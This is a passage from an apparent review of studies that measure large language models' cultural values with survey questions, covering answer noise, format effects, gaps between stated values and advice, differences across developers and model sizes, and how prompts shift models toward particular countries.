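For some models, though, the ratio is too low. Anthropic's API doesn't let users set a seed, so Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude at deterministic settings and recorded a σ_seed of 0 on every question. That zero doesn't measure how much Claude's answers vary in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that even at a temperature of 0.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries in a subjective task, choosing emojis for tweets, when each query was asked five times.

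### Changing the format of the survey

Nguyen and Ahmad kept the answer options fixed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also varied the options in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They used five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind survey studies of models: that results are stable, that agreement with a culture on some topics extends to other topics, and that prompts can make a model represent a given culture.

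To test stability, they reversed the order of the options in 180 opinion questions, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the fifteen countries in their data. They also had the models rate job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

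Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The cultural map's trust question has the same weakness, because a model with no view must still be classed as trusting or wary.

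Results on a few topics may not extend to others, but this problem is not specific to language models. Khan and colleagues had models answer as people from 65 countries on a survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described cultures along six dimensions. They grouped the countries using only some of the dimensions and compared the result with the grouping based on all six. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a reason to distrust small sets of questions in general.

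In their last test, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of fifteen countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other, or 1.94 times with automatically optimised prompts. Part of this gap probably arises because a model's single answer must be one of four options, while a country's average can fall between them. The researchers say that their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid.

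How researchers pick an answer from a model's probabilities can matter as much as the prompt. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small models and measured the mean squared difference from human averages, with all answers rescaled from 0 to 1. When Mistral-7B reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers at random, the difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he took the most likely output instead, as Tao and colleagues had, the difference was 0.188. The largest difference between any two countries he compared, Germany and Iran, was 0.069.

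Libovický also checked whether the model's sampled answers to different questions correlated with each other as American respondents' answers do. Across repeated runs, the mismatch was 1.62 on his measure, compared with at most 0.95 between any two countries. A model can therefore match a population's answers to each question without combining opinions as real people do.

The multiple-choice format may itself make a model's map position unreliable, since users seldom give chatbots a list of options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested five models on the ten map questions, asking them to answer as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. It presented each question with the normal options, with the options in reverse order, as an open question that demanded a clear stance, and as an open question that did not. GPT-4o assigned the open answers to survey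 options, agreeing with the researchers on 95.7% of a sample of 200. When answering in English as a Bangladeshi, GPT-4o matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the normal options but on only four with the order reversed.

Kabir and colleagues offer fairly weak evidence for their conclusion that models come closer to human answers when they can respond freely. With English prompts, an open format gave the best result in ten of fifteen combinations of model and country, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Chance alone would give seven or eight, since two of the four formats were open. DeepSeek-R1 did best with ordinary multiple choice when answering as a German. The published results for Bengali add little, because three of their four columns repeat the English figures shifted by one place, apparently a copying error.

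Open questions let a model avoid taking a position. The German and American personas did this in about 5% to 7% of cases, mostly on God and abortion, and the Bangladeshi personas never did. Kabir and colleagues think this avoidance reflects German and American respect for private choices. It could also be a habit from post-training that the Bangladeshi persona happens to override.

### From survey answers to advice

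Even perfectly consistent answers might reveal little about how a model behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models to rate 300 statements about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests. The answers were highly consistent across thirty repetitions. But when 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings correlated only 0.09 on average with the models' self-ratings. Psychologists would call the questionnaire reliable, because it gives repeatable results, but not valid, because it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. A low noise-to-signal ratio likewise shows only that a model's answers are repeatable.

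The studies closest to cultural values mostly use Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes tradition, security and benevolence. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with a value in a given country and setting, then had them choose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases. This gap is real, but smaller than chance would produce. If a model had favored the value at random in three-quarters of cases on each task, roughly as often as these models did, its answers would have conflicted in about 38% of cases.

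Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a weaker link between models' stated values and their choices. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions, with each option expressing a different value. The values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. The correlation for 47 Americans was 0.41, so people weren't much more consistent. The models' choices were also almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, although their questionnaire answers differed more. Two models that look different in a survey might therefore give much the same advice.

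*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' answers to values questionnaires with how likely each model was to produce prepared replies to real users' queries. Human raters had already linked the replies to particular values. Two versions of a values questionnaire gave similar rankings of the models' values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the rankings from the replies were only about 0.3. The most troubling result for research on personas is that demographic personas changed the questionnaire answers in the directions seen among real people but produced no such change in the replies.

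In *Exploring the value-action gap*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lakerveld (2026) tested personas based on the cultural map. Each persona was a list of positions on ten topics, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. The models rated their agreement with a value and then chose one of six actions in a moral dilemma. Lakerveld measured the distance between the two responses on a scale from 0 to 2.

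| Persona | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.564 |
| Near the centre of the map | 0.379 | 0.438 |
| At the edges of the map | 0.491 | 0.546 |
| Mixed, such as religious but accepting of abortion | 0.563 | 0.647 |

Most personas made the models more consistent, but the improvement for personas near the centre is partly an artefact, because models with these personas gave mild responses to both questions, and mild responses are never far apart. On a second measure, which checks only whether the value and the action point in the same direction, these models were no more consistent than models without a persona. The persona description was also in the prompt for both questions, so the models may have just repeated its wording. Models with mixed personas were the least consistent, although many real people hold such combinations of views.

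None of these four studies directly compares a model's map position with the advice it gives. However, researchers have begun to calculate positions from choices in everyday scenarios, as in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026).

### The lean toward self-expression

The broadest finding of survey studies, that models lean toward self-expression, has survived most of these changes. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map under the standard prompts, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese. The models' average position was only 0.39 units from that of the GPT models in Tao and colleagues' study. Changing the tone strengthened the lean on average.

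Studies that don't use questionnaires also provide evidence of consistent preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a single scale of preferences to each model's choices. The fitted preferences were coherent, especially in larger models, and similar across model families. This method treats inconsistent answers as random noise around a stable preference. But averaging out noise can't correct for a missing neutral option, so Khan and colleagues' objection still applies.

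The agreement between the ten models is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. The two models that refused to answer might have differed from the rest, and all the prompts were in English. The models also disagreed on the vertical axis, where some scored as traditional and others as secular. The evidence supports only the claim that models tend toward self-expression when prompted in English.

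### Measuring a model before and after finetuning

Finetuning studies have the advantage of comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. If a friendly prompt moves the model half a unit to the right both before and after training, the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one position from the other. They should therefore use the same prompts both times and report the change under each one. Suppose a model moves an average of 0.8 units toward Egypt across thirty prompts. The wording hardly matters if the change is between 0.6 and 1.0 units under every prompt, but readers can conclude very little from the average if the change ranges from 1 unit away from Egypt to 2.5 units toward it.

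A consistent change in map position could still come from finetuning in general rather than from the values in the training data. To check this, researchers can train another copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text. Repeating the main training with a different seed would show how much of the change is due to chance.

Researchers should also choose their prompts, temperature and scoring rules before they see any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can later pick the setup with the most flattering results. Libovický advises taking dozens of samples per question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recommends reporting the effects of rewording that preserves meaning separately from the effects of spelling or format changes, because they reveal different weaknesses.

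Opposite changes on two questions can cancel out on the map, so a study needs to report all ten answers, along with the number of refusals before and after training. Finetuning might make a model answer a question it used to refuse, leaving no earlier answer to compare. The fairest comparison then uses only the questions the model answered both times.

If the aim is to bring models closer together, the noise-to-signal ratio needs a fixed denominator. Successful training would reduce σ_culture, which would raise a model's ratio even if its answers were as steady as before. For example, halving σ_culture on abortion from 1.46 to 0.73 would double GPT-4o's ratio from 1.38 to about 2.75. Researchers can avoid this by dividing by the σ_culture from before training, or by the spread between countries.

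Finally, a study should test the model's advice as well as its survey answers. This is especially important because Song and colleagues' personas changed the questionnaire answers without a matching change in the replies, and finetuning on survey answers could do the same. A single model judging which values the advice expresses may have its own cultural bias. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, uses three judge models, one Western, one Middle Eastern and one Chinese, and counts an answer as authoritarian only if all three agree.

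## How much models differ by developer, family and size

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map lean toward self-expression, but they are far apart within that half. The table gives their positions under the standard prompts and their straight-line distances from GPT-4o.

| Model | Developer | Horizontal | Vertical | Distance from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, US | 3.66 | 0.18 | – |
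| Yi-6B | 01.AI, China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba, China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.8 |
| Phi3-Mini | Microsoft, US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral, France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI, US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Google, US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alibaba, China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 3.7 |
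| Qwen2.5-3B | Alibaba, China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.2 |

The two models closest to GPT-4o and the two furthest from it are all Chinese. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, is almost four times as far from it as Qwen2.5-7B is. The widest gap within a family is between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are 4.8 units apart. The average distance is 3.0 units between models from the same group (Chinese or Western) and 3.3 units between models from different groups. Without the two smallest Qwen models, the average between groups falls to 2.0 units.

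Noise weakens some of these comparisons more than others. The 4.8-unit distance between the two Qwen models is reliable, since both were among the steadiest models in the study. The distance between the two OpenAI models is also larger than any shift that a change of tone produced. The short distances are less reliable. Yi-6B had a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 on nine of the ten questions, and GPT-4o was also among the noisier models, so the short distance between them could be partly due to chance. A change of tone could move Mistral-7B by more than its distance from GPT-4o.

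Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer under every prompt to nine of the ten questions, but this consistency may not reflect an opinion. A small model might simply favour a particular number or letter, and Nguyen and Ahmad did not reverse the order of the options to check. Models from the same developer are sometimes similar, as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were in Tao and colleagues' study.

*The Economist* found a similar pattern among larger and newer models when it placed 25 of them on the map in June 2026. The investor Tunguz, who summarised the results, writes that most were on the self-expression side but surprisingly far apart. GPT-4o was very close to DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was very close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash. The latter pair were the two models furthest toward self-expression. But DeepSeek's own R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of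 the vertical axis, and xAI's Grok was the only outlier toward traditional values. Tunguz gives no distances or measure of noise, so the close pairs call for the same caution as GPT-4o and Yi-6B. Still, the results make it less likely that the scatter in the table is peculiar to small models.

### Chinese and American models

The map shows how far models are from each other. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people, using ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered 19 WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. They also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. Each model answered every question twenty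 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American people.

They measured cosine similarity after standardising each respondent's ratings around that respondent's own average, so that a model that rated everything highly wouldn't look different from a person who ranked the same acts in the same order. Because of this adjustment, the scores can run from −1 to 1.

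On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country had no detectable effect on the gap.

The WVS result is stronger than the one from the moral questionnaire. On the questionnaire, even the average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so a model could score as American without having American values. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all twenty models leaned toward Americans by substantially more than the Chinese average did. But the WVS comparison excludes five models, two of them Chinese, because they refused some of the questions every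 time. It also omits topics such as security and political regimes, for which the researchers had no Chinese answers. The Chinese government's requirement that domestic models reflect socialist values would be most likely to affect answers on those topics.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) covered more topics in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, with 144 WVS questions and 66 countries. They asked eight models to estimate what percentage of respondents would choose each option. Their score is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the scores for two countries when the prompt was in English and named no country.

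| Model | Developer | Match with China | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | 0.835 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, China | 0.827 | 0.854 |
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | 0.815 | 0.847 |
| Aya-23-35B | Cohere, Canada | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 0.795 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI, US | 0.782 | 0.799 |

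All eight models matched Germans better than they matched Chinese people. The three Chinese models averaged 0.813 for China, and the four American ones 0.814. China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, along with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya, Bangladesh and Jordan. The best match was the United States, at 0.897.

These scores need a baseline, because any model that spreads its percentages sensibly will score well on a country whose answers are close to the world average. So Liu and colleagues calculated how well the world average matches each country. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were among DeepSeek-R1's best matches, but the world average matched them better. Relative to this baseline, the model matched the United States about as well as expected, some other developed countries better, and most of the rest worse.

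Some researchers do find a divide between Western and Chinese models. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports that Western models consistently favour individualistic values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favour relational ones such as harmony. Haslett and colleagues cite an older study that compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie and suggested a similar divide, although its only human sample was thirty Chinese university students.

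The two sets of results are compatible because one compares models with each other and the other compares models with people. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, Americans rate harmony at 4, American models at 4.5, Chinese models at 5.5 and Chinese people at 8 (invented numbers). The Chinese models then value harmony more than the American models do, as Kan and colleagues found. But the Chinese models are 1.5 points from Americans and 2.5 from Chinese people, so they still answer more like Americans. A study that compares models only with each other can't detect this similarity.

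The choice of questions also affects which models look alike. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* describes a February 2025 test in which France's Mistral, China's DeepSeek and America's Claude all emphasised following rules, while other chatbots put more weight on self-direction. This grouping crosses national lines and separates models that the map would place together, since none of the map's ten questions is directly about following rules.

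The language of the questions may matter more than the developer. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, put 260 WVS questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3. They used the survey's own wording in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each question 300 times. They then plotted the twelve model-language combinations, placing similar sets of answers close together. The combinations clustered by language, with all four models' English answers on one side and their Chinese answers on the other.

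Switching between English and Chinese barely changed a model's answers to most questions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers was near zero for these, and a minority of questions accounted for the large differences. When Han and Liu put people and models on a common ideological scale, the models were clearly separate from human respondents in all three languages. Models from different developers did disagree on some questions, most of all on whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy. Haslett and colleagues' comparison didn't include questions of this kind.

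In Haslett and colleagues' study, a model's similarity to a group of people on the WVS questions rose by 0.042 when the prompt was in that group's language, but by only 0.008 when the model came from that group's country. Language had about five times the effect of origin, but both effects were small compared with the models' 0.30 bias towards Americans.

### Larger and smaller models

Model size has no consistent effect on values in Nguyen and Ahmad's data. GPT-4o-mini is more traditional than GPT-4o, but the two smaller Qwen2.5 models are far more secular than the 7-billion-parameter version. Of the three Qwen2.5 models, the middle-sized one is the least self-expressive.

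Larger models aren't reliably better at representing people either. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) used the moral questionnaire to compare several models with people from 19 cultural contexts, and found that larger models' answers weren't consistently closer to people's. In Liu and colleagues' results, the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23 matched Chinese respondents slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Aya-23 and GPT-3.5-turbo generally scored low across countries, but that could be because they were among the older models.

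Anthropic's models are the main example of a family whose members give similar answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 WVS questions on which countries differ widely, covering topics such as religion, gender, tolerance and political authority. Its answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came fourteenth, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. The order near the top is uncertain because the confidence intervals for Germany and the United States overlap considerably. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, had the same cultural profile.

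This result differs from the 3.1-unit distance between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the methods differ too. A correlation, like cosine similarity, ignores how extreme the answers are, so two models could correlate almost perfectly and still be far apart on the map. Haiku 4.5 was also released after Sonnet 4, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and version.

Pourdavood claims that Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries on a majority of the questions. As on the map, a model with firm answers will look extreme beside national averages. If 60% of a country's people choose 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable and the others average 6, the country's average is 8.4. A model that answers 10 is then more extreme than that average, even though most people there gave the same answer. Claude did answer firmly, giving the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions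 that it answered more than once. The result therefore shows that Claude doesn't reproduce the disagreement within countries, but not that its views are alien to people.

### Versions of one family

Surveys can miss differences that users notice. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and between twenty languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, it had expressed in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together, much as Inglehart had with survey answers, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

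The four resulting axes are deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. They describe how a model treats a user and have no obvious counterpart on the cultural map. Together they account for only 15% of the variation between conversations.

Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential of the three models, and Opus 4.7 was the most cautious. Their average positions on the axis from deference to caution were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If each model's scores follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by about 85%, so a single exchange would hardly be enough for a user to tell the models apart. Over many conversations, Opus 4.7 would give more unprompted warnings and blunter criticism.

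A model's version mattered at least as much as its tier. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.33 standard deviations apart on caution and 0.31 on depth. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were about 0.05 apart on both, although they differed by 0.27 on warmth. A study that treats "Claude" or "GPT" as one respondent may therefore be out of date after the next release.

Anthropic also found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes these differences or how much of the variation users would want.

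### Why the models lean the same way

Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean toward self-expression comes less from training data than from asking models ten questions in English. Haslett and colleagues' study counts against the strong version of this view. When they compared models with Chinese people, they used Chinese questionnaires and a different set of questions, yet the models still resembled Americans more. The survey may exaggerate the lean, but English prompts alone don't cause it.

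The most common explanation is English-heavy training text. Tunguz puts the English share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, at 46%. If English text were the only cause, models trained on more Chinese or Arabic should move toward the values of people who speak those languages. But Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the Qwen2.5 models stay on the self-expression side, and that AceGPT shows no sign of moving toward Arab countries. Neither case is a clean test, because Chinese developers also train on English text, and AceGPT is an existing model with added Arabic training, so it could have kept its earlier lean.

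The amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to how well models match its speakers' values. Slovakia and Mongolia were among DeepSeek-R1's closest matches, though little of the internet is in Slovak or Mongolian. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues found in *Whose Values Prevail?* that models were biased toward Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, but also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

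A second candidate is post-training, including the feedback of human raters. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same pretrained base, so differences between them must come from later training. R1's match with China was 0.022 higher than V3's, but only 0.002 higher than GPT-4's. Its match with Germany was 0.026 higher than V3's and 0.008 higher than GPT-4's. Later training can evidently change a model's answers by more than the gap between two companies' models. But much of R1's later training was aimed at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

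On 75 questions that the WVS repeated in three waves, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best, which Liu and colleagues see as another sign of feedback. Raters work in the present, so their preferences would favour recent opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the growth of social media could have the same effect by making recent text more plentiful, and they can't separate the two causes with their data. Feedback also doesn't easily explain why the models weren't pulled toward China, if Chinese companies rely on Chinese raters. Those raters may be younger and better educated than the Chinese public, but none of these studies has data on them.

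Models from companies that don't use Anthropic's constitution share Claude's cultural leaning, so the constitution can't explain it. Pourdavood argues that the constitution could still strengthen the leaning in Claude, noting that Anthropic drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When he removed the system prompt, Claude refused more often but otherwise gave the same answers, so the values must come from training. In a second test, he rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Adding a sentence that named the user's country changed the tone of the advice but didn't change its position for any of the twelve countries he tried.

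None of this isolates the constitution's effect, because every Claude model he tested had also been through the same pretraining and feedback. On the map, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less self-expressive than all but one of the other nine models in the table, which casts doubt on the idea that the constitution pushes it further towards self-expression. A better test would change only the constitution. Pourdavood describes a similar experiment, in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write the principles and the resulting model showed less bias than one trained on the researchers' version. Repeating it with people from Egypt or China would show how much the choice of authors matters.

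The last explanation is distillation, training one model on another's output. A model distilled from an American one could acquire its values along with its skills, even if the developer's staff and raters are Chinese. That would explain why models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are so similar, but so would training on similar web text, which now includes a lot of chatbot writing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train one copy of a base model on another model's answers and a second copy on human-written answers, then check whether only the first moved toward the other model. The studies here compare finished products, whose developers seldom disclose their training data.

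## What prompts and activation steering change without retraining

Whatever causes the lean toward self-expression, anyone can shift a model's answers without retraining it. The easiest way is to change the prompt, and people who have the model's weights can also alter its internal state while it runs. Finetuning is worthwhile only if it works better than these methods. A finetuned model may come closer to Egypt's values than its default persona did and still do no better than the original model with one more sentence in the prompt.

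### Adding a country to the prompt

The best-known method is cultural prompting, which Tao and colleagues tested on their five GPT models. The table gives the average distance to a country, in map units.

| Model | Default persona | Country personas | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
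| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

GPT-4o's average distance fell by about a third, to 1.57 units, which is still roughly the distance between its default persona and Uruguay. The distance fell for some countries but rose for others. GPT-4o's default persona was 4.10 units from Jordan, while its Jordanian persona was 0.36 away. For Finland, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland it rose by about two units each.

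Part of the reason is that a model that starts 0.20 units from Finland can get at most 0.20 units closer, and any move longer than 0.40 units leaves it further away than before. Naming Finland moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.23 units (2.43 − 0.20), even though its answers as an "average human being" were already close to Finland's.

Taiwan needs another explanation, because the default persona was 2.40 units away, which left plenty of room to improve, yet the Taiwanese persona ended up 3.94 away. Stereotyping may be the cause, since people write more about what sets a country apart than about what it shares with its neighbours. In tests reported in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described a Dutch person's ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama 3.1 began several of its answers as a Russian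 with "Comrade". Asking at temperature 0 could make the exaggeration worse. We can't tell from the distances whether the Finnish persona overshot Finland or moved in some other direction.

Cultural prompting also doesn't guarantee that models agree with each other. The default personas of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were at most 0.66 units apart. When the prompt named a country, the two models' personas were on average 1.57 and 1.77 units from that country, so they could be more than three units from each other.

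### Users, personas and forecasts

How a prompt mentions a country affects the result. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared describing the user ("I am from Egypt"), assigning a persona ("Answer as if you are from Egypt"), and asking for a forecast ("How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"). A fourth version named no country and changed only the language. The researchers put 101 WVS questions to four models in thirteen pairings of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt or Spanish with Mexico.

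They scored each answer by how much closer it was to the matching survey respondents than the model's ordinary English answer was. For questions with ordered options, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance, so scores are fractions of the scale's length. A negative score means the prompt moved the model away from the people it was supposed to match.

| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Forecast |
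|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Forecasts came closest for every model except Claude, for which the three framings were about equally close. GPT-5.4's and Gemini's forecasts beat their personas in all thirteen pairings. Gemini's result is less reliable because it gave usable forecasts for only 79% of the questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

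The models' answers changed much more than they improved. GPT-5.4's forecasts differed from its ordinary answers by 0.261 on average, but their distance from the survey was only 0.073 smaller, falling from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the models gave one answer per prompt, and no single answer can match a population whose members disagree.

The wording may also have put the persona prompt at a disadvantage. Every English prompt ended with an instruction to choose, if unsure, the option that "best matches your view". After "Answer as if you are from Egypt", "your view" could mean the Egyptian's or the model's own. The forecast prompt is less ambiguous because its question is clearly about other people.

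The low scores for the user prompt aren't necessarily a failure, because someone who mentions being from Egypt hasn't asked for the opinions of an average Egyptian and might object to getting them. The researchers take no position on how far a model should adapt in this case.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all improved most for Jordan, with large gains also for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. Every model was hard to improve for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's got worse for all three countries. The pattern resembles the results for Finland and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. A model can get much closer to Jordanians' views by giving more religious answers overall, but one whose answers already resemble those of the British needs small corrections on particular questions.

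The topics fit this explanation. Religion and science was the best category for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, with a gain of 0.187 for each. Results were poor on questions about institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than the survey found and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. If a model has only the label "traditional" for a country, it has little basis for predicting answers about courts or elections.

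Models built for a particular region did no better. When Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, was asked for forecasts, its answers moved slightly away from those of Arab respondents (−0.022), while the answers of all four large models moved closer. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, and its size may explain this result more than its training text does.

### Prompt language

A user can seek an Egyptian answer from a model by asking in Arabic or by describing an Egyptian in English. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the two approaches in ten models from late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey in eleven languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Each language was paired with one country, except Arabic, which was paired with Egypt or the Arab countries as a group. One prompt asked in the local language for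 the perspective of "a human". The second named a nationality in the local language, and the third named it in English.

They measured success with two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. For each question, they checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country as people's do. For each country, they checked whether the models rated the questions in the same pattern as its people, for example accepting divorce more readily than suicide.

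| Prompt | Across countries, WVS | Across countries, Hofstede | Across questions, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, named nationality | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Naming the nationality helped more than switching languages, and doing both was no better overall than naming the nationality in English. Switching languages changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes had little to do with real differences between countries. This qualifies Han and Liu's finding that models' answers cluster by language, since different models' answers in Chinese may resemble each other without resembling Chinese people's answers. In the newer models too, switching languages alone did almost nothing to bring answers closer to the survey, and for three of the four it made the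 match slightly worse.

The correlations across questions look fairly high mainly because the models matched Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States well under almost any prompt. When told in English to answer as Indians, the models correlated 0.20 with Indian respondents and 0.72 with Americans. Their Arab personas matched Indians much better (0.57) than their Indian personas did. The Arab personas also matched Iranians (0.67) better than Egyptians (0.48), although the Egyptian figure rests on fewer questions because the survey there left out homosexuality and sex before marriage. The word "Arab" seems to produce generally traditional answers that could come from any of several countries.

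Country personas also differed too little from one another on moral questions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured this spread by dividing the standard deviation of the country averages by their mean. On abortion, the result was 0.45 for people's answers and 0.18 for the English-language personas' answers. On homosexuality, the figures were 0.59 and 0.29.

### Personas built from values

Naming a nationality in a prompt gives the model very little information about a person's opinions. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used prompts that describe the opinions themselves. They had a language model turn each of real respondents' answers to the ten map questions into a sentence beginning with "You". Ten such sentences make up one persona. The model under test then answered 35 other WVS questions as that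 persona, and the researchers averaged its answers over many personas from the same country.

The sentences had to be narrow to work well. If a sentence described a person only as disapproving of homosexuality, the model might also treat that person as conservative about everything else. Sentences written to prevent this gave significantly smaller errors than the others.

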